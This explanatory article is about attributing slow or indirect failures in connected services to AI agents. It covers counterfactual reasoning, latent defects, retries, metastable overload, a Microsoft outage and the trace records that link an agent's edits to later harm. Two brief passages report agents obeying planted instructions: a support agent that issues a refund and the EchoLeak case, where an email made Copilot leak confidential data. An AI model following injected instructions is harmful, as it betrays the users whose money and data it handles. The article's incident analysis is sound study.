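# Attributing slow or indirect harms in connected systems to an AI agent

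## What does it mean to say an agent caused a failure elsewhere?

Large online businesses run on many services, which are separate programs, usually run by separate teams, that each do one job and call on others for the rest. For example, before a shop's checkout service takes a payment, it calls an inventory service to confirm that the goods are in stock, and the inventory service looks this up in a stock database. Checkout therefore depends directly on the inventory service and indirectly on the database. Engineers call a service *downstream* of any system it depends on, directly or indirectly. Faults in upstream systems tend to show up in the downstream services that customers use.

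Companies increasingly let AI agents change such systems. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools with some independence. It may adjust settings, release code or restart machines without an engineer watching each step. If a downstream service then slows or fails, its operators need to know whether the agent contributed. Attribution means establishing which action, by which agent or person, made a difference to an outcome.

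In an invented example, a retailer's agent finds on day 1 that some of the inventory service's look-ups in the stock database are failing. The agent raises the limit on retries from 2 to 4, so a single look-up can now involve up to five attempts instead of three. Fewer look-ups fail, and for two weeks nobody notices anything else. On day 15 checkout slows, and an order that normally goes through in 1 second takes 3. The question is whether the agent caused the slowdown.

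### The counterfactual test

The standard way to make the question precise is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the agent left the setting alone. Write Y for the time an order takes on day 15, Y(1) for that time if the agent raises the retries on day 1, and Y(0) for that time if it does not. The effect of the action is then

Y(1) − Y(0).

The retailer knows Y(1), the order time with the change, because the agent did raise the retries and monitoring shows 3 seconds. Nobody knows Y(0), the order time without the change, and the operator's graph would look the same whatever it was. If orders would have taken 1 second, the change added 2 seconds. If they would have taken 3 seconds anyway, say because a promotion began that morning, it added nothing. If they would have taken 4 seconds, the extra retries made checkout 1 second faster.

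No one can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so no one can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Inferring the effect therefore requires assumptions. Holland's example is a light switch. When you flick it and the light comes on, you feel sure you know both outcomes only because you assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. You would be less sure if the light had been flickering by itself. An operator who sets the retries back to 2 on day 16 and watches checkout recover also relies on assumptions. The inference holds if day 16 is otherwise like day 15 (Holland's term is temporal stability) and if two weeks at the higher setting had no lasting effect (causal transience). The operator has to argue for both, because in a live shop promotions end and backlogs linger.

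An effect is also always relative to some alternative. Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), point out that "the causal effect of aspirin" is meaningless until someone states the dose, the duration and what the patient would take instead. For the retailer, "4 retries rather than 2" is one contrast and "4 rather than 3" is another. "The agent rather than the engineer on duty" is different again. If the engineer would have made the same change that afternoon, the setting made a difference to checkout and the agent's involvement made none. (Nor does a measured effect of zero always acquit: Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, found that a step which demonstrably acts can still return exactly zero, a difficulty that belongs with harms that have several causes.)

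This is one incident on one day. The average effect over many days or many shops can often be estimated when a single effect cannot, but the average can mislead about a particular incident. *Causal Inference* gives the example of twenty relatives of Zeus, ten of whom would die if all twenty had a heart transplant and ten of whom would die if none did. The average effect is zero, even though the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Four retries might likewise have no effect on checkout on average and still have caused the whole problem on day 15.

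### Why "it happened after the agent acted" falls short

The order of events gives an investigator Y(1) and a date. It supplies nothing about Y(0).

Recent changes are still a sensible place to begin. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, recommends asking what touched a system last, because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. One of the chapter's own cases shows how soon that question can stop being useful. An application on App Engine, Google's hosting platform, became nearly ten times slower on a Saturday. The latest code and configuration changes had gone out days before, a brief spike in traffic could not explain a slowdown that lasted for days, and no other application on the same infrastructure was affected. The only reason to blame the days-old release would have been that it was the most recent change.

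Holland quotes John Stuart Mill, who held in 1843 that observation without experiment can establish sequences but cannot prove causation. Holland also discusses a more exact account published in 1970 by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In that account, an event is a *prima facie* cause of a later one if it makes the later one more probable, and a spurious cause if a still earlier event accounts for the connection. Suppose the retailer's stock database had been running out of capacity since before day 1. The shortage made look-ups fail, which led the agent to raise the retries, and as the shortage grew worse it slowed checkout. The retry change would then reliably precede the slowdown without contributing to it. This pattern is probably common with agents, since companies deploy many of them to respond to early signs of trouble.

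### Four questions that pass for one

A review that concludes "the agent caused it" may be answering any of four questions, and the answers can come apart.

The counterfactual question is whether the outcome with the action, Y(1), differs from the outcome without it, Y(0). The size of the difference is a separate question. If the agent's change accounts for half a second of the slowdown and the promotion for the other second and a half, "the agent caused it" is true in the sense that the agent made a difference, but misleading about how much. A difference can also look large in relative terms and small in absolute terms. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a treatment that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, which triples the risk and harms two more people per million. Likewise, a retry setting that triples the number of failed orders could do serious or negligible harm,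 depending on how many orders failed before.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, another chapter of the handbook, defines a root cause as a defect in a software or human system that, if repaired, gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. It allows that one incident may have several root causes. This definition leaves reviewers a good deal of choice. At the retailer, the candidates might include the higher retry limit, a database with no spare capacity, and a rule that let the agent change a live setting without review. If removing any one of them would have prevented or reduced the slowdown, each is a contributing factor. Which one the reviewers call the root cause depends partly on what they can change. The database team will see a capacity problem and the people who run the agent will see a permissions problem, and both can be right.

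Responsibility depends partly on these answers, but none of them settles it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, treat identifying the causes of a harm as a first step towards establishing liability. The further steps are legal and organisational. According to *The Phantom Agent*, a law article, existing doctrines attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals, much as they attribute an employee's conduct to the employer. At the retailer, that could mean the engineer who set the agent its task, the team that gave it its permissions, or the company as a whole. Finding that the effect was 2 seconds rather than half a second would not by itself make any of them more or less responsible.

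### Slow, indirect and diffuse harm

The retailer's slowdown, if the agent did cause it, is both a slow harm and an indirect one, but a harm can be either without the other. A harm is slow when a long time passes between the action and the damage. This can happen inside one machine, as when an agent turns on detailed logging and the disk fills up three weeks later. A harm is indirect when it passes through several links, which can take only seconds. For example, a bad network change can cut off the login service and make every service that needs a login fail within a minute.

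Slow and indirect harms are hard to investigate for different reasons. When a harm is slow, other things can change and old records may be lost before anyone investigates. When it is indirect, the evidence is spread across several teams, each of which sees only its own part of the causal chain. Google's engineers write that "one person's symptom is another person's cause." For example, slow database reads are a symptom to the database team and a cause to the team whose website is slow.

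In diffuse causation, harm arises from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. A slow or indirect harm, by contrast, may have a decisive action that is hard to find. Diffuse harm can also be quick and direct. For example, thirty agents that each schedule a modest nightly job on the same database can overload it on the first night.

### The Gradient Institute's framework

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses some of these distinctions in a framework for organisations that deploy agents. The Gradient Institute study was published in August 2026 for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It separates causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the principal, meaning the human or organisation on whose authority the agent acted.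 These two types correspond to the questions above about difference and responsibility, but leave out size and root cause.

On this account, causal attribution can fail because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record, or because no decisive step exists.

The record of what an agent did may be incomplete. Suppose the retailer's agent platform deletes its logs after a week, so that by day 15 the only remaining sign of the change is a number in a configuration file. Reid and colleagues propose execution-chain logging, which records each agent's actions, handoffs to other agents, intermediate outputs and context. They would file each record under an ID for the running copy of the agent, since two copies of the same model may have done different things. If kept long enough, these logs would show the change on day 1. They would not show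 how it led to the slow checkout on day 15, because no agent need act in between. The harm passes through an inventory service and a database, which are ordinary software, so someone has to link the agent's logs to theirs.

Now suppose every record survives, and the records show that on day 1 the agent read an alert, concluded that the look-up failures were momentary, wrote the new limit, checked that failures had dropped and closed the ticket. Writing the limit was the step that changed the system, but the step that carries out a harm is often not the one that settled on it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that falls for a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The call that issues the refund only executes the decision made in the step before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point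 at which the relevant error entered the run, or at which an actor responsible for stopping it irretrievably missed a chance to do so. By that definition, if the agent was wrong to conclude that the failures were momentary, the retailer should look at that conclusion.

Reid and colleagues treat better record-keeping as the remedy for this kind of failure, as they do for the incomplete record. That seems doubtful, since by their own description the record here is already complete. The counterfactual test would help if applied on a smaller scale, by changing one step and seeing whether the outcome changes, as *Causal Agent Replay* does. In the retailer's case, re-running the agent with a different diagnosis will show whether it still writes a 4, but not what checkout would have done two weeks later, because that outcome lies outside the agent's run.

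Suppose instead that no single step was decisive. In the same fortnight, a pricing agent began checking stock levels more often, a second agent lengthened the time checkout waits for an answer, and an engineer moved a report onto the stock database. Each change was reasonable, and the system could have absorbed any one of them alone. Reid and colleagues hold that an investigator can attribute such an outcome only to the participating agents as a set. The engineer's part in this example shows that the set may need to include people too. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability beforehand, to system owners or approvers, so that it does not depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. The retailer would then have someone to answer for the slowdown, but this would not settle what caused it. Reid and colleagues also note that an injured party may have no decisive contributor to seek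 redress from, and they leave that problem to lawyers and regulators.

Principal attribution fails for more mundane reasons. The retailer's change log might show that an account named "automation" raised the retries, but four agents and a deployment script all use that account. An agent may also serve several teams without recording whose task it was doing, or nobody may have linked its ID to an accountable owner. The company can address these problems by giving each agent its own identity in the access system, tying that identity to a named person, and stopping agents from borrowing other people's credentials. Reid and colleagues think mature standards already exist for all of this, and their optimism seems fair here.

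Attribution becomes harder when the causal chain crosses between companies. If an outside supplier runs the inventory service, each side keeps its own logs, and by default nobody can join them. The proposed controls are a shared identity system, a shared log that reveals tampering, and records that each participant signs cryptographically for its own segment. According to the framework, a signature commits the participant to the record but "does not prove the action happened", so a signed entry can still be false or mistaken. Even a company that can see everything its own agents do cannot see a pattern that spans other companies' agents, so the framework also calls for shared incident reporting and monitoring of the whole population of agents.

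The framework's most serious limitation for an operator is that it assumes an agent caused the outcome. Reid and colleagues write about systems of several interacting agents, and they call it "trivial" to identify the responsible agent when there is only one. The retailer in the original example has only one agent, but it does not yet know whether that agent caused the slowdown. A failing disk in the stock database could equally explain it. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of how to divide financial losses between an agent's decisions and faults in the underlying infrastructure, points out that a method varying only the agent's steps cannot represent an infrastructure fault. Such a method can only attribute the loss to something the agent did, so it is correct exactly when the agent is the cause. An investigator who opens only the agent's log on day 15 restricts the inquiry in the same way.

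## How can an action do damage weeks later and several services away?

A look-up in a stock database and a call between services each take milliseconds, so if a change on day 1 slows checkout on day 15, something must have preserved its effect in between. It could be a setting that does no harm until conditions change, a quantity that slowly approaches a limit, or a wrong value that stays in a table until a program reads it. Harm spreads between services because they share machines, wait for one another's answers and repeat failed requests. A problem in one service therefore means extra work or waiting for others.

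A Microsoft outage in November 2026 involved several of these mechanisms in turn. Exchange Online, the company's email service, failed around the world for almost a day on 12 November. In a preliminary report on 15 November and a final one on 20 November, Microsoft traced the failure to software it had released in July, more than three months earlier.

### A defect that waits for a trigger

A latent defect is a fault that does no harm until some condition or event, called the trigger, turns it into a failure.

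Microsoft's defect was in its networking gateway, the servers that connect users to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services. In July the company gave these servers a Windows update to fix an earlier problem, but the update introduced lock contention. A lock lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, and contention arises when many processes have to wait for the same lock. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the contention exhausted a server's processor and memory, and that it is worse on newer machines. Those have more cores, the parts of a processor that run tasks side by side, so more tasks can compete for the lock at once.

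Microsoft had taken the usual precautions. According to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), it released the update in stages over several weeks, and engineers saw no issues. They had also run load tests, but only on older, weaker hardware. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the test traffic differed from real traffic. The tests therefore showed that the update worked under milder conditions than it would eventually run in. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

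Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November. About fifteen hours before the collapse, the chat and meeting service Teams had automatically switched from a separate gateway to the one Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity was out of service. Then the North American working day reached its peak. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as within normal operating limits and states that it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

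The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. The difference matters for attribution because somebody decides to carry out maintenance, whereas a fault may involve no decision.

Microsoft's final report also says, "This change was not caused by AI tooling," presumably meaning the July update. The report's summary gives no evidence for the statement, which does not cover the maintenance or the switch of Teams traffic. Still, there is no reason to attribute the outage to an agent. The outage is useful here as a well-documented example of a delay that would have been just as long if an agent had written the update.

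An investigator who looked only at recent changes would have found the Teams switch and the maintenance but missed the July change. The defect's age also made it harder to undo. Large companies can normally withdraw a bad release within minutes, but Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the product, wrote that the tools for doing so could not quickly reverse a change several months old. Microsoft lists the time it took to identify the defect among the main reasons for the slow recovery.

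The retailer's new retry limit may be a latent defect of the same kind. Suppose each attempt to read the stock database fails with probability p, independently of the others. With up to r retries, the average number of attempts per look-up is

1 + p + p² + … + pʳ.

If one attempt in ten fails, allowing two retries gives an average of 1.11 attempts per look-up, and allowing four gives 1.1111. The agent's change adds about 0.1% to the database's work, far too little to notice. If half the attempts fail, the averages are 1.75 and 1.94, and the change adds nearly 11%. The setting is the same in both cases, but the retries are used more often when more attempts fail.

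### Queues near saturation

Whether an extra 11% of work matters depends on how busy the database already is. A simple queue model shows why. Let S be the service time (the average time a server takes to handle one request), λ the number of requests that arrive per second, and ρ = λS the utilisation (the fraction of time the server is busy). Let T be the average response time, including the wait.

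A new request finds N others ahead of it on average. The server needs S for each of them and S for the new one, so

T = S(N + 1).

The average number of requests present also equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays, a result known as Little's law:

N = λT.

Substituting this into the first equation gives T = S + ρT, and therefore

T = S / (1 − ρ).

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that service times follow an exponential distribution, and that the load stays steady for long enough to average over. Real systems meet these assumptions only roughly, but the shape of the curve matters more than the exact values. At 50% utilisation a request takes 2 service times on average, and at 80% it takes 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5.

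Now suppose that a group of identical servers, each with its own queue, runs at 80% and loses 14% of its machines. The remaining 86% have to carry all the traffic, so their utilisation rises to 0.80/0.86, or 93%, and the response time rises to about 14 service times. A loss of one-seventh of the machines has nearly tripled the wait. At a quiet hour, with utilisation at 50%, the same loss would have raised it only from 2 service times to 2.4. With utilisation above 86%, the remaining servers could not keep up at all, and the queue would grow for as long as the load lasted. (Only the 14% comes from the Microsoft outage. The other figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out lock contention, which would make matters worse by lengthening the service time itself.)

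By the same arithmetic, the agent's action can be harmless in one week and harmful in another. Suppose the retailer's stock database can handle 1,000 attempts a second and receives 480 look-ups a second throughout the fortnight. Assume also that a failed attempt takes the database as long as a successful one. On day 1, one attempt in ten fails. On day 15, a promotion sends many shoppers to the same few products. Their orders compete for locks on the same stock records, and half of all attempts fail.

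| Day and retry limit | Attempts per look-up | Database utilisation | Response time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 2 retries | 1.11 | 53% | 2.1 service times |
| Day 1, 4 retries | 1.11 | 53% | 2.1 service times |
| Day 15, 2 retries | 1.75 | 84% | 6.3 service times |
| Day 15, 4 retries | 1.94 | 93% | 14.3 service times |

The change makes no visible difference on day 1 but more than doubles the response time on day 15. An engineer who tested the setting carefully on day 1 would still have approved it. The table also shows that the promotion alone would have raised the database's response time from 2.1 service times to 6.3, so the agent's change made an existing slowdown worse. Dividing the blame between joint causes is a separate problem.

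### Retries and load shifting

A local failure spreads because the usual responses to it move work elsewhere or create more work.

Large services run on many interchangeable servers, and when one stops responding, software called a load balancer sends its traffic to the rest. This works well while the rest have spare capacity. If ten servers are running at 80% utilisation and one fails, the other nine run at 89%. If a second fails, the remaining eight run at 100%, and their queues grow without limit. The redirected traffic has then made healthy servers fail too, which engineers call a cascading failure.

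Microsoft's gateway failed in this way. After the Teams switch, isolated servers began to fail in some regions. As each one dropped out, the balancing software sent its traffic to servers that were still working. These had the same July defect, and the extra traffic made them more likely to lock up. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Microsoft partitions its network to keep a failure within one region, but according to Information Age, the partitions failed to stop the cascade because of what the company called "a separate issue".

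Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) shows how quickly the failure spread, using data from Kentik, a service outside Microsoft that tracks internet traffic across many broadband providers. Exchange traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, shortly after 17:30 UTC. Within another eight minutes it had collapsed across most of Canada and the United States, and by 17:52 the failure had reached Brazil, India and London. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84%. Microsoft dates the start of the incident to 16:20, more than an hour before the collapse. Both times may be right, since the first isolated failures could have affected some users well before traffic collapsed.

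Microsoft moved traffic for Teams, SharePoint and the file-storage service OneDrive to other routes, and partially restored them earlier than Exchange Online. Exchange Online had no other route, which Microsoft attributed to "scale reasons," according to Office Watch.

Retries add to the damage because they create new work when a system can least handle it. During the outage, email programs and phones kept trying to reconnect. Infoblox found that connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level for the time of day, while responses fell to about 73% below it.

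In a chain of services, retries also multiply. Suppose the retailer's checkout service repeats a failed call to the inventory service up to twice. Before the agent's change, one order could cause up to 3 × 3 = 9 attempts on the stock database, and afterwards up to 3 × 5 = 15. Neither the checkout team nor the agent would see that figure in its own settings, because it is the product of limits in two services.

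### Overload that outlasts its trigger

An overloaded system usually recovers once the extra load goes away, but in a metastable failure it does not. Bronson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) summarises their informal description of such failures as degraded modes of operation that persist and sustain themselves. A metastable failure needs a trigger, such as a spike in load or a loss of capacity, and a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

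Retries are the best-known sustaining effect. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a system that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. Something briefly slows it down, and answers begin to arrive after the callers' time limit. Each caller gives up and tries again, so the system now receives 560 requests a second, 280 of them retries. It cannot keep up, so its answers stay late and cause more retries, even after the original disturbance has ended.

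Such a system can be fully busy yet complete almost no useful work, because it spends its time on requests whose callers have stopped waiting. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) simulated a single server with retries and found that the queue, once full, had not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell, and useful work remained close to zero.

A cache, a fast store of recent answers that spares the database from repeating work, can create a feedback loop, as retries can. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes a February 2022 outage at Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which the cache stopped holding enough answers and more requests went to the database. The database became overloaded, so the cache could not refill from it. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* objects to defining metastability as persistent overload, because some important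 incidents never show up as overload.

These failures are rare but cause a surprising share of the outages that make the news. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports figures from a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, which found that at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in a decade were of this type. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the incidents studied. The study covers only failures that companies chose to describe, so the proportions may not hold for the many smaller incidents that nobody writes up.

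A higher retry limit can turn a system that always recovers into one that may not. Suppose the retailer's database receives 300 look-ups a second, rather than 480, and a backup freezes it for half a minute. Every attempt fails during the freeze. With 2 retries, the database then receives at most 300 × 3 = 900 attempts a second, below its capacity of 1,000, so it works through the backlog and recovers. With 4 retries, it may receive 300 × 5 = 1,500 attempts a second, and the backlog would then grow. The agent's change would have done no harm until the first freeze, when it could have stopped the shop.

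At 480 look-ups a second, the database could get stuck under either retry limit, since even three attempts per look-up add up to 1,440 a second. Suppose the extra load from the agent's change made it get stuck on day 15. If the operator set the retries back to 2 on day 16, checkout would stay slow, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had nothing to do with it. To clear the backlog, the operator would have to turn retries off for a while, which would bring the load down to 480 a second.

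Microsoft's engineers faced a similar problem through the night of 12 November. They restarted many servers, tried to bypass the faulty components and changed settings on some machines, but nothing had worked by 22:00 UTC. Each server that came back received a flood of waiting traffic and locked up again. At 07:20 the next morning they began to install an update that restored the earlier Windows code. They had to restart each affected server before and after installing it, and they worked in large batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Infoblox saw traffic begin to return at about 11:20. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the impact ended at 16:10, after 23 hours and 50 minutes, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November.

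Infoblox classifies the outage as a metastable failure, and the timing supports this. Exchange stayed down even after the American peak had passed, Teams had moved its traffic elsewhere and connection attempts had eased overnight. But the July defect remained on the servers until engineers removed it, so nobody can tell whether the waiting traffic alone would have kept them down.

### Slow accumulation and bad data

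Some delayed harms need no trigger, because the action itself starts a process that takes weeks to reach a limit. The standard example is a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished with. Suppose that on day 1 the retailer's agent turns on an optional feature in the inventory service, and the feature leaks 24 megabytes an hour. If the service has 8 gigabytes to spare, it will run out after about 333 hours, or just under fourteen days. Look-ups then slow down or fail, and so does checkout, although nothing unusual has happened that day. The logging example, in which a disk fills up over three weeks, works the same way.

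Accumulation is easier to spot than a latent defect, provided someone looks at the right graph. With a memory leak, memory use climbs in a straight line from the day of the change, whereas a latent defect may leave every graph flat until it is triggered. But restarts can hide a leak. If the inventory team releases new code every week, each release restarts the service and empties its memory, so the leak never reaches the limit. The service fails the first time the team goes two weeks without a release, perhaps over a holiday. An investigator who looks for a change just before the failure will find none, because the leak reached the limit only when the releases stopped.

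Bad data can take even longer to cause harm. Suppose the agent tidies the product catalogue on day 1 and enters the weights of 200 products in grams, in a field where the delivery service expects kilograms. The database accepts the entries because they are valid numbers. No program reads them until day 15, when the shop puts those products on sale. The delivery service then treats a 500-gram kettle as weighing 500 kilograms and finds no courier that will take it, so checkout cannot quote a price for delivery.

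In this case the delay depends on when a program first reads the data, and it could as easily have been an hour or a year. The error message comes from the delivery service, whose code is correct and may not have changed in months. Undoing the agent's edit may not be enough, because by day 15 other systems may have copied the wrong weights into caches, reports and backups. Someone has to find every copy and every decision that relied on the bad data, which is more work than changing the retry limit back to its old value.

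### Why the alarm sounds somewhere else

Companies set their most urgent alarms on the services customers use, because failures there cost money. Checkout therefore has a strict limit on how long an order may take, while the stock database, which customers never see, may have a loose limit or none. Checkout's response time also includes the inventory service's, which includes the database's, so a modest delay at the database can push checkout over its limit after several attempts.

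The Microsoft outage involved a lock in Windows, but its symptoms appeared in distant products. Microsoft reports that some people could not create or retrieve print jobs, some administrators could not open the company's data-protection portal, and the AI assistant Copilot Cowork might answer a prompt but fail to fetch the user's mail or calendar. A team responsible for any one of these products would have seen it fail but found nothing wrong with its own code.

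Load shifting can also make healthy parts of a system look like the problem. The first high-priority alert reached Microsoft's engineers at about 16:20 UTC and concerned Exchange Online. Many servers had unexpectedly stopped working, and the remaining ones were overloaded because they had taken on the extra work. The engineers could see the high load, but the obvious explanation was too much traffic, and according to Information Age they didn't rule that out until 19:20, about three hours after the alert. The load measurement was correct, but it was compatible with two causes that need different remedies. Adding servers helps with extra traffic, but a defect that disables servers will disable the new ones too.

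Kentik's figures show connection attempts well above normal, which is consistent with this diagnosis. The attempts rose after Exchange had stopped answering, because devices kept trying to connect. The extra attempts then helped to prolong the failure. An engineer who looked only at the number of attempts that evening could easily have concluded that they had caused the failure.

At the retailer, the changed service might even look better than before. With half of all attempts failing on day 15, a look-up fails completely one time in eight with 2 retries, but one time in thirty-two with 4, because the extra attempts turn many failures into slow successes. On the inventory team's error graph, the agent's change would appear to be working as intended, while the checkout team would see its orders slow down.

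## What records link an agent's action to a later failure?

On day 15 the checkout team has slow orders and no fault in its own code. To link the slow orders to an agent's edit two weeks earlier, an investigator has to follow an order through the services that handled it, then find out how those services came to be set up that way. Tracing follows the order well, but it covers only the few seconds the order takes, so the investigator needs other records for the two weeks before.

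### How a trace follows an order

A trace is a linked record of the operations that one request or task sets off across services. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation's name, the service that ran it, when it started and ended, and whether it failed.

When a customer presses "buy", the checkout service generates a random trace identifier and opens a first span with its own identifier. Checkout attaches both identifiers to its request to the inventory service. The inventory service opens a new span, copies the trace identifier into it and records checkout's span as the parent. It then opens another span for each attempt to read the stock database. Every service sends its finished spans to a central store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent entries to arrange each group in a tree.

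For one slow order on day 15, the tree might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Checkout places the order | 3.0 s |
| B | A | Inventory service confirms the stock | 2.2 s |
| C | B | Database attempt 1, fails | 0.5 s |
| D | B | Database attempt 2, fails | 0.5 s |
| E | B | Database attempt 3, fails | 0.5 s |
| F | B | Database attempt 4, succeeds | 0.6 s |

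Most of the delay lies in the database attempts, and the fourth attempt is a clue. Under the old limit of 2 retries, the inventory service would have given up after the third. (The order would not necessarily have been quicker, since checkout might then have repeated the whole call.)

The clue is visible only because the inventory team gives each attempt its own span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for traces, and its format for calls to language models uses one span for the whole call, including automatic retries (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). If the inventory team recorded its look-ups that way and added no count of attempts, the four attempts would look like a single slow attempt.

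### Where the trace breaks off

The agent's work on day 1 may also have a trace, but under a different identifier, and no request connects it to the order on day 15. Traces break like this wherever one program stores data that another reads later.

A message queue holds work until a program is ready to take it. Checkout might put a "pack this order" message in a queue and close its span at once, and the warehouse program might take the message an hour later and start a new trace. To connect the two traces, checkout writes its trace identifier into the message, and the warehouse program records a link to that trace. A link works better here than a parent span because the program may take messages from a hundred different orders in one batch.

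A clock starts a scheduled job, so no caller passes on a trace. If the agent schedules a stock report for 2 a.m. every night, each run starts a new trace that doesn't link back to the agent. The scheduler can provide that link by recording which version of the job's definition each run used and who wrote that version.

Failures that pass through a shared database are harder to trace. In the earlier example of the 500-gram kettle, the agent wrote the wrong weight into the catalogue and the delivery service read it two weeks later. The trace of the failed order contains the read but not the write. A version stamp on the catalogue entry, giving the time of the last write and the number of the change behind it, links the entry to the agent. But if the stamp holds only the latest write, a nightly job that rewrites every entry will replace the agent's stamp with its own, even if it leaves the weight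 alone. Data lineage, a record of which jobs and tables each piece of data came from and which ones it later fed, is more reliable. Investigators can also follow it forward to the caches and reports that copied the wrong weight.

A changed setting leaves the least evidence linking it to a later failure. Every look-up after day 1 uses the new retry limit, but nothing in a look-up refers to the edit. The operator needs a change history that lists the old value, new value, time and author of every edit. It also helps if the inventory service records its settings version on each span. Without that, an investigator can still search the history but has to guess which services to check and how far back to go. In the Microsoft outage, a version number on each server's records would at least have put the July software on the list of possible causes, however old it was.

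Gaps in the records can also mislead. OpenTelemetry (2026) pointed out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. An investigator who finds no agent activity on day 1 should check that the agent's logging was working that day.

### What an agent adds

An agent's edit depends on its model, its instructions and whatever it happened to read, so the record has to include more than it would for an ordinary script. If a script had raised the retry limit, its name and code would explain the edit fairly well.

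The record of an action should start with the agent's own identity, since a borrowed login would point investigators to the wrong person. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends that developers record how an agent gained access to each tool, for example with the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account the agent created for itself.

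The record should then name whoever delegated the task. If an engineer asks a planning agent to reduce look-up failures, and the planning agent passes the job to another agent that edits settings, the record should name both the engineer and the planning agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name, version, model and conversation. As of April 2026 it had no field for the person or agent that delegated the task, so a company has to add one.

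Model and prompt versions matter because either can change while the agent's name stays the same. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that answered, which in its example are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". A team can track prompt changes by giving the agent a new version number whenever anyone edits its instructions.

Each tool call should appear with its arguments and its result, and the trace identifier has to reach the tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which agents call tools, now fixes the names under which a call carries the identifiers. The main one, `traceparent`, holds a single line such as

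`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The four parts of `traceparent` are the format version, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier, and a flag for whether the caller recorded the trace. According to the Model Context Protocol standard, traces would break if some software put a prefix on the name `traceparent`. The retailer's settings tool can copy the trace identifier it receives into the change history, so anyone who later finds the edit can open the agent's whole run.

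The hardest part to recover is what the agent read before acting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's inputs come from several places, which can make it difficult to reconstruct exactly what it saw. They write about tests of agents, but the difficulty is at least as great in a live business. The retailer's agent might combine a task from an engineer, an alert from the monitoring system, hidden instructions from the model's provider and a page from the company's internal guide. If that page recommended more retries on day 1 and someone corrected it on day 9, an investigator who reads it on day 15 will struggle to explain the agent's choice. The log therefore needs a copy of the page, or at least its version number.

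### What to report and what to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell and colleagues, August 2025) addresses a gap in existing databases of AI incidents, which rely on news stories and voluntary reports that seldom contain the logs needed to identify a cause. One of its cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public accounts describe what happened, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Those explanations call for different fixes, and telling them apart would require the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.

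The framework sorts possible causes into system factors (such as training, standing instructions and the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the available information) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind. They then match records to causes. The agent's change logs can reveal a system factor, such as a faulty update, and tool errors can reveal a contextual one. The model's written reasoning and its actions are relevant to all three.

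Because full logs contain private data and trade secrets, Ezell and colleagues propose a short report for general use and a fuller archive for investigators who ask. The report would give the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive running details such as the random seed, a description of each tool and what it allowed the agent to do, and redacted parts of the log. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the rest:

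- complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers
- documentation of the system, and a log of changes for each new version
- for each tool, what the agent tried to do, what information and errors came back, and the state of the tool before, during and after.

At the retailer, an archive of the settings tool's state before and after the edit would preserve the 2 and the 4. But like the execution-chain logs that Reid and colleagues propose, the archive covers only the agent's own work, so connecting the edit to the failure at checkout still requires the services' stamps and histories.

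### The OpenTelemetry conventions

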